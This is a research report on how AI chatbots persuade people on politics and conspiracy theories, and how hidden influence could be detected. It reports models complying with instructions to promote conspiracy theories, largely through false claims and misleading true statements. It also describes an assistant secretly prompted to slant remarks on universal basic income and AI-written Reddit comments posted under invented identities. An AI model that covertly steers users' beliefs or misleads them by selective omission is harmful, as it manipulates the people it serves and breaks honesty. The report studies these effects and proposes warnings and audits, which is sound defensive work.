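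When the accurate version did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the ordinary model's effect, largely through paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A chatbot can mention that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, leave out that investigators found no sign of one in the present case, and let the user draw the conclusion. An accurate summary of a strike can mislead in the same way by omitting the workers' grievance. Instructing a chatbot to be truthful removes invented evidence but still leaves it considerable freedom to choose which facts to include.

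The accuracy instruction would probably weaken political persuasion less than it weakened persuasion toward conspiracy theories, because true arguments are easier to find for and against a minimum wage than for a faked moon landing. These experiments did not test that directly.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that Costello and colleagues tested alongside Claude, Gemini and Grok, behaved much like the accurate version without being instructed to. It complied with only about a fifth of the requests to promote a theory and usually argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, though most leading models in early 2026 didn't.

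If the chatbot had tried to convince a participant, the researchers told them afterwards that it had been misleading, and an AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. In the experiment with the unprotected GPT-4o, belief then fell by 19 points, to almost six points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with the ordinary GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction.

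The correction here rebutted specific false claims minutes after people had read them. In the writing experiments, people were told in general terms that the assistant was biased, which did nothing to undo its effect because it gave them no reason to revise a particular belief. This difference suggests that a correction has to address the content, which is much harder outside an experiment because somebody has to know what the chatbot told each user.

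People were more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Conversations that debunked a theory reduced the proportion of people who would publish a post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Conversations with Claude or Grok that promoted a theory increased that proportion by about nine points, which could be due to chance.

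### Why the results differ

Other research seems to contradict the finding that AI is more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive, with an average difference of 0.02 SD. The small difference doesn't mean that AI failed to persuade anyone.

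Those studies differ from the later comparison with experts in two ways. First, Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, and the models they covered ran from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Second, seven of their 12 comparisons used a single written message, often under 200 words. If chatbots persuade through the amount of information they can deliver in a conversation, holding the human and the AI to the same short format removes most of the chatbots' advantage, much as limits on speed and length brought the AI down to the debaters' level.

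The results also varied so widely between the seven studies that the average describes none of them very well. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the type of model, the subject and the format together, AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages, but they warn that 12 comparisons are too few to support such an analysis. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The Science study was much larger, so it could detect differences of two or three points that a smaller study would miss.

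Newer models also appear to be more persuasive. In work with Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, Chen, Kalla and others found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and human campaign material. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) then tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Conversations with these models raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5.

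These figures measure how many people came to support a policy, so they can't be compared with the scale points in the other studies. The comparison also favors the chatbots, because watching a video of 30 to 60 seconds takes a voter much less time and effort than seven exchanges in which the chatbot writes more than 600 words.

Chen and colleagues found a fairly stable ranking of models by persuasiveness. In their second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the stated position of 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%, relative to a control group. Each figure is considerably uncertain, but Claude also came first and Grok generally last in an experiment three months earlier with slightly older models. A company's general reputation for safety therefore doesn't indicate how persuasive its model can be when instructed to persuade.

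One of their results is hard to reconcile with the information mechanism. They reused, word for word, the instruction that had worked best in the Science study, which told the model to supply facts, and on average it made no difference. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4% of people to 11.0%. They also had a model rate how heavily each conversation relied on sources and numbers, but these ratings had no clear connection with how far people moved.

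Chen and colleagues suggest that the instruction works on some models and not on others. That is plausible, since newer models may supply plenty of facts without it, but it doesn't explain why the instruction made GPT-5 less persuasive. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, such as by calling their state representative, and conversations with such appeals showed the largest shifts. An instruction to focus on evidence may have led GPT-5 to make fewer of these appeals. But a chatbot may also suggest a phone call mainly to people it has already persuaded, in which case the appeals would be a result of persuasion and not its cause.

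Chen and colleagues' rating of sources and numbers also differs from a count of claims, since a chatbot can make thirty claims without citing a source. In the comparison with experts, the number of claims tracked persuasiveness for both humans and AI, and cutting the AI's output reduced its effect. The amount of information is still the best-supported explanation for why chatbots win these contests, but Chen and colleagues' results make it unlikely to be the only one, or to apply equally to every model.

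### Paid to listen

Everyone in these experiments took part because researchers paid them. They hadn't looked for a political argument, and most would probably have ignored one that arrived unasked on their phones. In the Science study, people could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee. They stayed for seven, which suggests they found the conversation interesting, but they had already set the time aside. In the comparison with experts, the median persuasive conversation on policy lasted 14 minutes, far more attention than a campaign usually gets from a voter who disagrees with it. As Rand points out in Waldron's article, a chatbot can persuade only people who are willing to talk to it.

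The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in the comparison with experts, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

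An effect of 1.9 points is still remarkable nearly a year after a 15-minute text conversation, and repeated conversations might preserve more of it. Whether they do depends on how often people discuss politics with a chatbot when nobody pays them. The one long field experiment tested hidden persuasion and found little effect (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). A student who asks for four paragraphs on a rail strike has not agreed to a debate about it. She may read six claims instead of 37 and close the window before the assistant can answer any objections.

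## What eight weeks of hidden persuasion in everyday use achieved

Most users never ask an assistant for a political argument, so a realistic test of hidden persuasion has to let people talk about whatever they like. In the summer of 2026, three political scientists, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, built an assistant, gave it to American voters and secretly instructed it to argue with some of them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that eight weeks of use shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from one open conversation on the same subject.

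### How the experiment worked

The team emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Those who enrolled were somewhat more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in those states generally. Their new assistant could search the web, read uploaded files and hold spoken conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could transfer a summary of their preferences to the new one.

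For four weeks, the researchers paid people to get used to the assistant by doing tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The team then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- In the hidden-persuasion group (1,422 people), the assistant argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everybody with no conditions.
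- The control group (1,106 people) used the assistant without this instruction.
- The open-persuasion group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey a chatbot plainly argued against their view of UBI.

The researchers chose UBI to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views about it, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, rent or automation. An AI company might also want to influence opinion on it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied UBI as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

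The secret instruction allowed the model one or two sentences about UBI per conversation, and only where they fit. An opponent of UBI who asked how to budget after losing a job might get ordinary advice, followed by a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would help people through such gaps. If the remark came in the last paragraph of a reply and a second model judged it forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. The researchers paid every participant $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on topics of their choice.

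### How often the assistant raised the subject

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to see a mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had seen at least one mention. The assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

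Suitable conversations were scarce, and the assistant didn't bring up UBI in most of them. The researchers estimate that each person had about 18 conversations in which UBI could have come up, and the assistant mentioned it in 11% of those, presumably because the instruction was so cautious.

Arguments for UBI were easier to fit into conversations than arguments against it. People whose assistant favoured UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose assistant opposed it. Assistants arguing against UBI also often conceded its benefits first. This may be why the effect of hidden persuasion was 0.057 SD on people who started out opposed to UBI but only 0.022 SD on those who started out in favour.

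### The size of the two effects

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect converted to a 0–100 scale | About 1 point | About 12 points |
| Change in support for paying adults $1,500 a month, towards the assistant's side | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about UBI | 54 words per conversation that mentioned it | 212 words |
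| Increase in users' feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. The one-point change in support for the monthly payment could easily be chance. Seven weekly surveys over the eight weeks, each with a single question about UBI, showed no detectable effect and no clear growth over time. The researchers compare the final result to the small effect that campaign advertisements have on how much voters like a candidate.

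### Why reach explains only part of the gap

Many people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument, which lowers the group's average. If the instruction had no effect on those people, the whole effect must come from the people who did encounter it. Being in the group raised the share who did so by 51 percentage points, which gives:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The 51-point figure is lower than the 60% above mainly because it includes only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Some mentions of UBI were too hedged to qualify.

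The open conversation had between ten and eleven times the effect of hidden persuasion. Limited reach accounts for a factor of two in that difference. If the assistant had made the same sort of remarks to everyone, it would still have moved them only about a fifth as much as the open conversation did.

Much of the rest is probably due to how short the remarks were. In a typical conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it came to 54 words inside an answer about something else, and a user who wanted help with a budget had no reason to dwell on them. Chatbots that argue openly persuade people largely by making many claims, and 54 words leave room for only a few. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation about UBI shifted opinions much more, by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

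The effect of a remark also seems to fade quickly. About a quarter of the people who answered the final survey had had a conversation suited to UBI in the previous 24 hours. Among them, the average effect of hidden persuasion was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD for those the argument reached. Among people with such a conversation in the previous seven days, the average was 0.059 SD. These figures are only suggestive, because people who talked about money the day before a survey may be easier or harder to persuade than other users.

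Fading also complicates the comparison between hidden and open persuasion. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people in the hidden-persuasion group had last seen a remark about UBI days or weeks earlier. In Hackenburg and colleagues' largest study, roughly two fifths of an open conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same were true here, the open conversation's effect would shrink from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD, or four times the hidden effect instead of ten. The team had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small.

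More exposure did not seem to make the persuasion more effective. The researchers used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings the assistant would get to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the first group's opinions did not shift more.

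This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that repeated persuasion has a larger effect. If every persuasive conversation had added the same small amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. Participants across the whole hidden-persuasion group averaged just 1.2 persuasive conversations, so we can't infer from the result what a year of frequent remarks would do.

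### What users thought of the assistant

People in the hidden-persuasion group rated the assistant 0.12 SD more biased than the control group did. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Measured in SD, hidden persuasion reduced the assistant's appeal about three times as much as it shifted opinion, which makes it a poor choice for a company that depends on subscriptions.

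Despite the damage, the two groups sent about the same number of messages and said they trusted the assistant about equally. But the researchers paid participants to use it, so the experiment can't show how many ordinary customers would have left. Participants may also have been unusually alert, because they had agreed to join a study in which they might encounter persuasive information.

A company could argue more forcefully, but users might like the answers less. The team took 437 messages that had led the assistant to mention UBI and generated new replies under the instruction to persuade openly. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the original reply higher in 67% of cases. This was a simulation, and real users might tolerate more pushing from an otherwise useful assistant.

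### Why homework is different

In ordinary use, most political subjects come up too rarely for this kind of influence. Immigration appeared in 0.3% of conversations on the researchers' platform and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. But when a teacher sets an essay on immigration, every pupil has a reason to ask about it, probably in the same week. The assistant doesn't have to steer them towards the subject, because they already want several paragraphs about it.

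The UBI result could greatly understate the effect of a slanted assistant on schoolwork. In that experiment, the assistant added remarks to answers about other topics. When a student asks for a summary of a rail strike, the slant can affect the whole answer, including which facts appear and which come first. She also has to read the answer with some care, since she needs it for her essay.

The closest evidence comes from a task the same team ran in July 2026, before the UBI experiment began. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a randomly assigned secret instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided instruction was much more forceful than the later one about UBI. It told the model not to volunteer any harms, to steer web searches towards evidence of benefits and to feature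 sources that supported those benefits.

| When the researchers measured opinions | Difference between the two versions |
|---|---|
| While the instructions were active | 0.168 SD |
| 3 weeks later | 0.101 SD |
| 5 to 8 weeks later | 0.06 to 0.08 SD |
| About 9 weeks later | 0.03 SD |

The initial effect was five times as large as that of the hidden remarks about UBI. It was similar to the 0.13 to 0.28 SD effects that Shu and colleagues found after people read slanted summaries of historical events. Well over half of the initial effect remained three weeks later, which is longer than a student usually spends on one essay. By nine weeks, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

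Most of the change was in beliefs about harm. People who had talked to the one-sided version were less likely to agree that too much social media harms young people, or that scientists consider it harmful. The belief about scientists was still about 0.1 standard deviations weaker eight weeks after the first measurement. But opinions on banning social media for children under 16, the most plainly political question in the survey, did not clearly change. A student might be misled about what researchers think without changing her view of the policy.

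These results suggest that hidden slant works better when people have to discuss a set topic, but they can't show that the set topic was the reason. Compared with the UBI experiment, this one had a different subject, a stronger instruction and an earlier first survey, any of which could have increased the effect. The team also compared the one-sided version with a balanced one rather than with an ordinary assistant, and had not registered the analysis in advance.

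The participants were also paid adults who were not being graded, as in most of the experiments on summaries and writing help. To settle the matter, researchers would need to randomly give students either a slanted or a balanced assistant for the same assignments and ask for their opinions weeks later.

### How much of everyday use is political

In the last week of September 2026, 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). This category includes following the news, researching policy for a course or a job, and dealing with government services. About 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only 0.01%, or about 25 of the 250,000 conversations Anthropic sampled.

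The shares of conversations about politics and elections rose sharply as voting approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. But they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, like judicial races and ballot measures. Voters know little about these contests, and open persuasion has worked best on people who know little about the subject. A yearly average would hide how much of the political use falls in a few days and concerns such contests.

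Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses a narrower definition. In data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026, politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Primary elections raised the political share by about 20% in the eight states that held primaries in May and had enough data.

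Homework was one of the most common subjects in the same data, making up more than 3.5% of all conversations, at least seven times the share for politics. Each conversation counts under its main subject, so a request for help with an essay on immigration may count as homework. The low figures for politics therefore probably leave out some of students' political questions.

Even a small share can amount to many conversations. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics every week. Evertune, an AI-marketing company, produced the estimate in research for a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats. Both companies stand to gain if campaigns worry about chatbots.

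Users sometimes ask an assistant how to vote, which gives it an opportunity to influence them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Taylor, a liberal Democrat who wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor, but couldn't decide between two of his opponents. She asked Claude how to vote strategically, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the city council member Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that Claude had a hidden preference, but if it had, Taylor would have had trouble telling it apart from strategic advice.

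### What happened in the 2026 midterm campaigns

Unlike the owners of popular assistants, campaigns usually have to start the conversation themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, and some are meant to change voters' minds. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that they also collect information about what each voter wants that campaigns can use in later messages.

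Few voters seem to have wanted these conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If that campaign had texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would have replied and 170 to 340 would have stayed that long. Even if the chatbot had persuaded all 340, it would have changed the minds of only 0.34% of the people it contacted. One campaign is limited evidence, but the result fits the main lesson of the UBI experiment, that reaching people is difficult.

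Tadepalli also draws a much bolder conclusion from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with about 90% of that spent by Republicans. If AI persuasion worked, Tadepalli reasons, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, Republicans did badly, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

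The election results can't support this conclusion, mainly because the spending was on advertisements, not chatbots. By early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 advertisements that campaigns and other groups had made or enhanced with AI. These cost just under $80 million, 83% of which was pro-Republican. A voter can't question an advertisement, even one made with AI. If these advertisements failed, that would reveal little about conversations with a chatbot, and even less about a slanted assistant that people choose to consult.

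Campaigns also used AI for work that voters never see. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republicans were using it more than Democrats, for instance to predict voters' responses to advertisements and to follow social media trends. But some Democrats, including Parsi, also used persuasive chatbots, so it is hard to say which party should have gained from those in particular.

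Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also considering the economy and the war with Iran. A method can be useful enough to gain a party one percentage point, and the party can still lose by eight.

The polls don't solve this problem, because successful persuasion need not produce any polling error. If an AI campaign changes a voter's mind in September, an October poll will record her new opinion. Polls also miss when some groups are less willing to answer or turnout differs from what pollsters expect. The same four-point error is even consistent with AI persuasion having worked. Most popular assistants lean left in tests, so perhaps they won over some late deciders for the Democrats, though there is no good evidence for that either.

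Tadepalli's argument is stronger for foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five cases scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. This is evidence that fluent text doesn't attract an audience by itself. But OpenAI could describe only the operations it had caught, and these mostly had to find readers for their posts, whereas an assistant's owner already has users.

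### Why success in experiments may not carry over

Simon considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. Persuading one voter with a large language model would cost a campaign $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with a million dollars could therefore persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is substantial, but far smaller than the low cost of generating text might suggest.

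Kalla also worked on the UBI experiment. Both studies separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments that pay people to debate a chatbot mostly measure acceptance.

A campaign has to pay for the attention of people who would rather ignore it. The owner of a popular assistant already has people's attention, but they are usually thinking about something other than politics. Neither problem arises when a student asks for help with a political essay, because she is already using the assistant and has chosen the subject. Simon's argument is a good reason to doubt that campaign chatbots will transform elections, but it is less reassuring about schoolwork.

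Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published a broader assessment, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Linch accepts that chatbots beat skilled people in narrow experiments but doubts that they do so in the real world. Using a definition of persuasion that also covers building relationships, attracting attention and deceiving people, Linch places current AI somewhere between the average person and the average professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. Linch bases this more on the apparent lack of real-world effects than on the experiments.

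That is reasonable for open persuasion, since people would notice a chatbot that won elections or sold millions of products. It is less convincing for hidden influence, because successful attempts would leave few visible signs. Outsiders mostly hear about clumsy attempts, such as Grok's remarks about South Africa. The UBI experiment is better evidence because its control group would have revealed an effect even if no user noticed it.

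Linch also argues that experiments can understate what AI can do, because researchers have to behave ethically. A team in Zurich went beyond the usual limits by secretly posting comments written by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The accounts ranked at roughly the 98th percentile of the forum's users for persuading people. In an OpenAI test, hired raters had placed GPT-4o's arguments for similar discussions at about the 78th percentile.

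The two percentiles measure different things, because people on the forum reported whether an argument had changed their minds, while OpenAI's raters judged its quality. Still, the Reddit case shows that hidden AI persuasion can work outside a laboratory when people have asked for arguments. Pupils also ask for arguments when doing homework, although most who ask for a summary have not asked anyone to change their mind.

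### What a determined company could do differently

The instruction in the UBI experiment was deliberately restrained, and a company willing to take more risks could take more of the opportunities to persuade users. Velez and colleagues also changed only the system prompt and did no post-training for persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on open argument, such training made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive. The same increase would raise the hidden effect from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD, which is still small. A company might get better results by training a model specifically to change opinions without making users suspicious, or by having it retrieve slanted sources, but the UBI experiment tested neither method.

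The study also tested only one issue. A company could slant answers about taxes, crime and immigration at once, and several small shifts in the same direction might affect which party someone prefers. But UBI should have been an easy issue on which to change opinions, and the researchers expect even smaller effects on issues that already divide the parties. Their payments and the economic topics on the home page also probably created more chances to persuade people than their own habits would have. Nobody has measured how far these factors offset each other.

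Even a very small effect could decide a close election. Suppose a million people vote and 200,000 of them use the same assistant. If hidden persuasion moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, 2,000 people would switch and the margin would change by 4,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total.

This calculation probably overstates the assistant's influence. The one-point change in the experiment was for an unfamiliar policy, and its margin of error ran from 1.6 points away from the intended view to 3.7 points towards it. The researchers also argued against each person's existing view, whereas many of the 200,000 users would already support the company's favoured candidate. The company could not win over those users, but it would still risk annoying them.

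## What protects users, and how hidden influence could be detected

The simplest safeguard is to warn people, before they start using an assistant, that it may favour one side. If the warning fails, researchers who audit the answers, the company or a regulator must catch the slant.

### Warnings before a conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments in which Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a short warning. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read that large language models make honest mistakes but can also have motives other than accuracy. They also read that someone can prompt the models "to persuade or manipulate", and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

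In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. On 0–100 scales, the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, though the second result was not quite statistically significant.

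Orchinik and Rand combined the results and estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. That figure depends on the method. The combined reduction was 2.1 points and the average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, which would make the reduction only a quarter. The two results probably differ because the calculations give different weights to the first experiment, where the chatbot seems to have persuaded people less.

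Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made almost no difference, so a general suspicion may be enough. A teacher could give a useful warning without knowing an assistant's instructions.

Telling people only that they are talking to an AI doesn't protect them from its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that represented a campaign for some policy. Opinions moved by 12.6 points among those who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. They moved by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label with the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side to argue for and an order to hide its aim. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label alone added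 almost no new information.

An operator that wants to influence people secretly will withhold its instructions or perhaps publish false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and verifiable by outsiders. They also expect the effect to weaken as people get used to the notice. A student who sees the same warning above every answer may stop reading it.

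### Distrust also weakens accurate answers

A warning can reduce a chatbot's influence even when the chatbot is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to talk them out of that belief.

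Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version, which added a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Of the people who saw this version, 22% completely abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 34% of those who saw no message.

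The researchers told Democrats and Republicans opposite stories about the same model, so an accusation of bias can work whether or not it is true. Politicians who dislike an assistant's accurate answers therefore have a reason to call it partisan. The strongest message also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally. Orchinik and Rand's more neutral warning had no significant effect on trust in AI, but they didn't test whether it also made people reject good information.

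A warning should help people tell good answers from bad ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that detect manipulation in chats, cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation. They became better at spotting it, but became better at telling true from false only when the lesson came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

### Why warnings may fail during writing

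Warnings did not help people who wrote essays with a biased assistant, possibly because a writing suggestion gives people less opportunity to argue than a conversation does. The suggestion appears as a possible next sentence, and the writer only has to decide whether it fits. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's chat transcripts, people who had seen the strongest message wrote more and argued more. Those who saw the chatbot's instructions in the British experiment also reported more counterarguing.

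*AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often when the warnings interrupted another task. This casts some doubt on putting a warning beside each biased suggestion, since students would see it while concentrating on their essays.

This explanation is only a hypothesis. The writing and conversation experiments used different models, topics and warnings, any of which could explain the different results. To test the hypothesis, researchers could randomly assign people to write or chat with the same model about the same topic, with or without the same warning.

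Reading a summary probably falls in between. A student could question it, but she has no obvious opponent and may not notice that anything needs questioning. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, makes a similar point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He says everyday steering can be indirect, as when someone asks a chatbot about dinner and it remarks that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

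### How repeated audits catch a change

Even a student who heeds a warning can't tell what a summary leaves out. Researchers can detect a change in what summaries omit by asking the assistant the same questions every month.

Suppose that in March, 30% of an assistant's summaries of strikes omit the workers' main grievance. A researcher repeats the test in June and wants an 80% chance of detecting a change, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If *p*₁ is the share in March and *p*₂ the share in June, the number of answers needed from each month is roughly:

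7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 350 answers per group, calculated as 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01. The 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level.

| Share of summaries that omit the grievance in June | Answers needed from each month |
|---|---|
| 35% | 1,370 |
| 40% | 350 |
| 50% | 90 |
| 60% | 40 |

With 50 answers from each month, the researcher could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 57%. The questions should also cover many strikes and vary in wording, because asking one question 350 times measures the answer to that question very precisely but shows little about the assistant's answers on strikes in general.

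The test should cover several languages, because an assistant can respond differently in each. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. The test should also vary the user's apparent politics and include subjects the user hasn't mentioned. In Timoneda's own audit, Grok was the only model that adjusted its answers on gun control to what users had said about abortion.

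Twenty subjects, three languages and five political identities give 300 comparisons. At 350 answers each, they require 105,000 answers a month. Even if nothing has changed, about 15 comparisons will look suspicious by chance. The researcher can repeat those with new answers, and on average fewer than one should look suspicious again.

Audits have to begin before anyone suspects a problem. Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because conversations with the older one, which is no longer available, had been saved. The same judge model scored both sets of answers. If researchers switch to a new judge between audits, they should use it to rescore the old answers, or they may mistake a change in the judge for a change in the assistant.

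Even a clear result shows only that the answers changed, not why.

### What audits miss

Most audits would probably have missed the hidden instruction in the eight-week experiment on universal basic income. Because supporters and opponents received opposite remarks, an average over both groups could have looked balanced. The subject also came up in only 3.4% of conversations, so a tester would need almost 90 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one mention, which wouldn't look suspicious by itself.

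Scripted users can't represent everything an assistant may have learned about a real person over months. Volunteers could fill part of this gap by donating their conversations. But people willing to share private chats may differ from other users, and nobody can rerun the same conversation with an older version of the assistant.

Audits can also miss influence on rare topics, because auditors choose their questions in advance. They will probably ask about abortion and immigration, but not about a school board election in one town. Monthly audits could also miss a line that an operator adds to the system prompt on the Friday before an election and deletes the following Wednesday.

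Open-weight models have no single version to test. An audit of the original Qwen, for example, reveals little about a homework app whose maker has retrained the model or given it a new system prompt. Someone would have to test each app separately, and researchers rarely study small ones.

### What companies disclose

A company can check its system prompt for political instructions much more easily than an outsider can. Anthropic and xAI both publish their system prompts, and Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since 2024. Anyone can therefore look for a suspicious line without collecting thousands of answers. An independent inspector with access to a company's servers could check that the published prompt is the one in use.

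Companies have also made general commitments to political neutrality. The most explicit, according to Timoneda, are OpenAI's Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave) and Anthropic's 2025 post on even-handedness. In the version of the Model Spec that applied during Timoneda's tests, the part on politics had the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Neither document explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred, and in the tests both companies' models treated liberals and conservatives differently on abortion.

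Timoneda proposes that developers publish four results for each topic whenever they release a model:

- the share of users to whom it gives a position
- how far that share depends on the user's politics
- how far the position itself depends on the user's politics
- what its refusals convey

These would be more useful than a single balance score, and testing one system with Timoneda's method costs little. Companies would still be testing themselves, so outsiders should be able to repeat the test on the version the public uses.

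Companies disagree about how closely to watch for harmful manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to address it through other rules instead, such as limits on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its equivalent policy because it was concerned about models that could cause severe harm by greatly changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

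Tests for manipulation measure what a model can do when told to manipulate people. They are unlikely to reveal a mild slant in ordinary summaries, and such a slant can persist even when the model is told to be accurate.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that offer AI systems there, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

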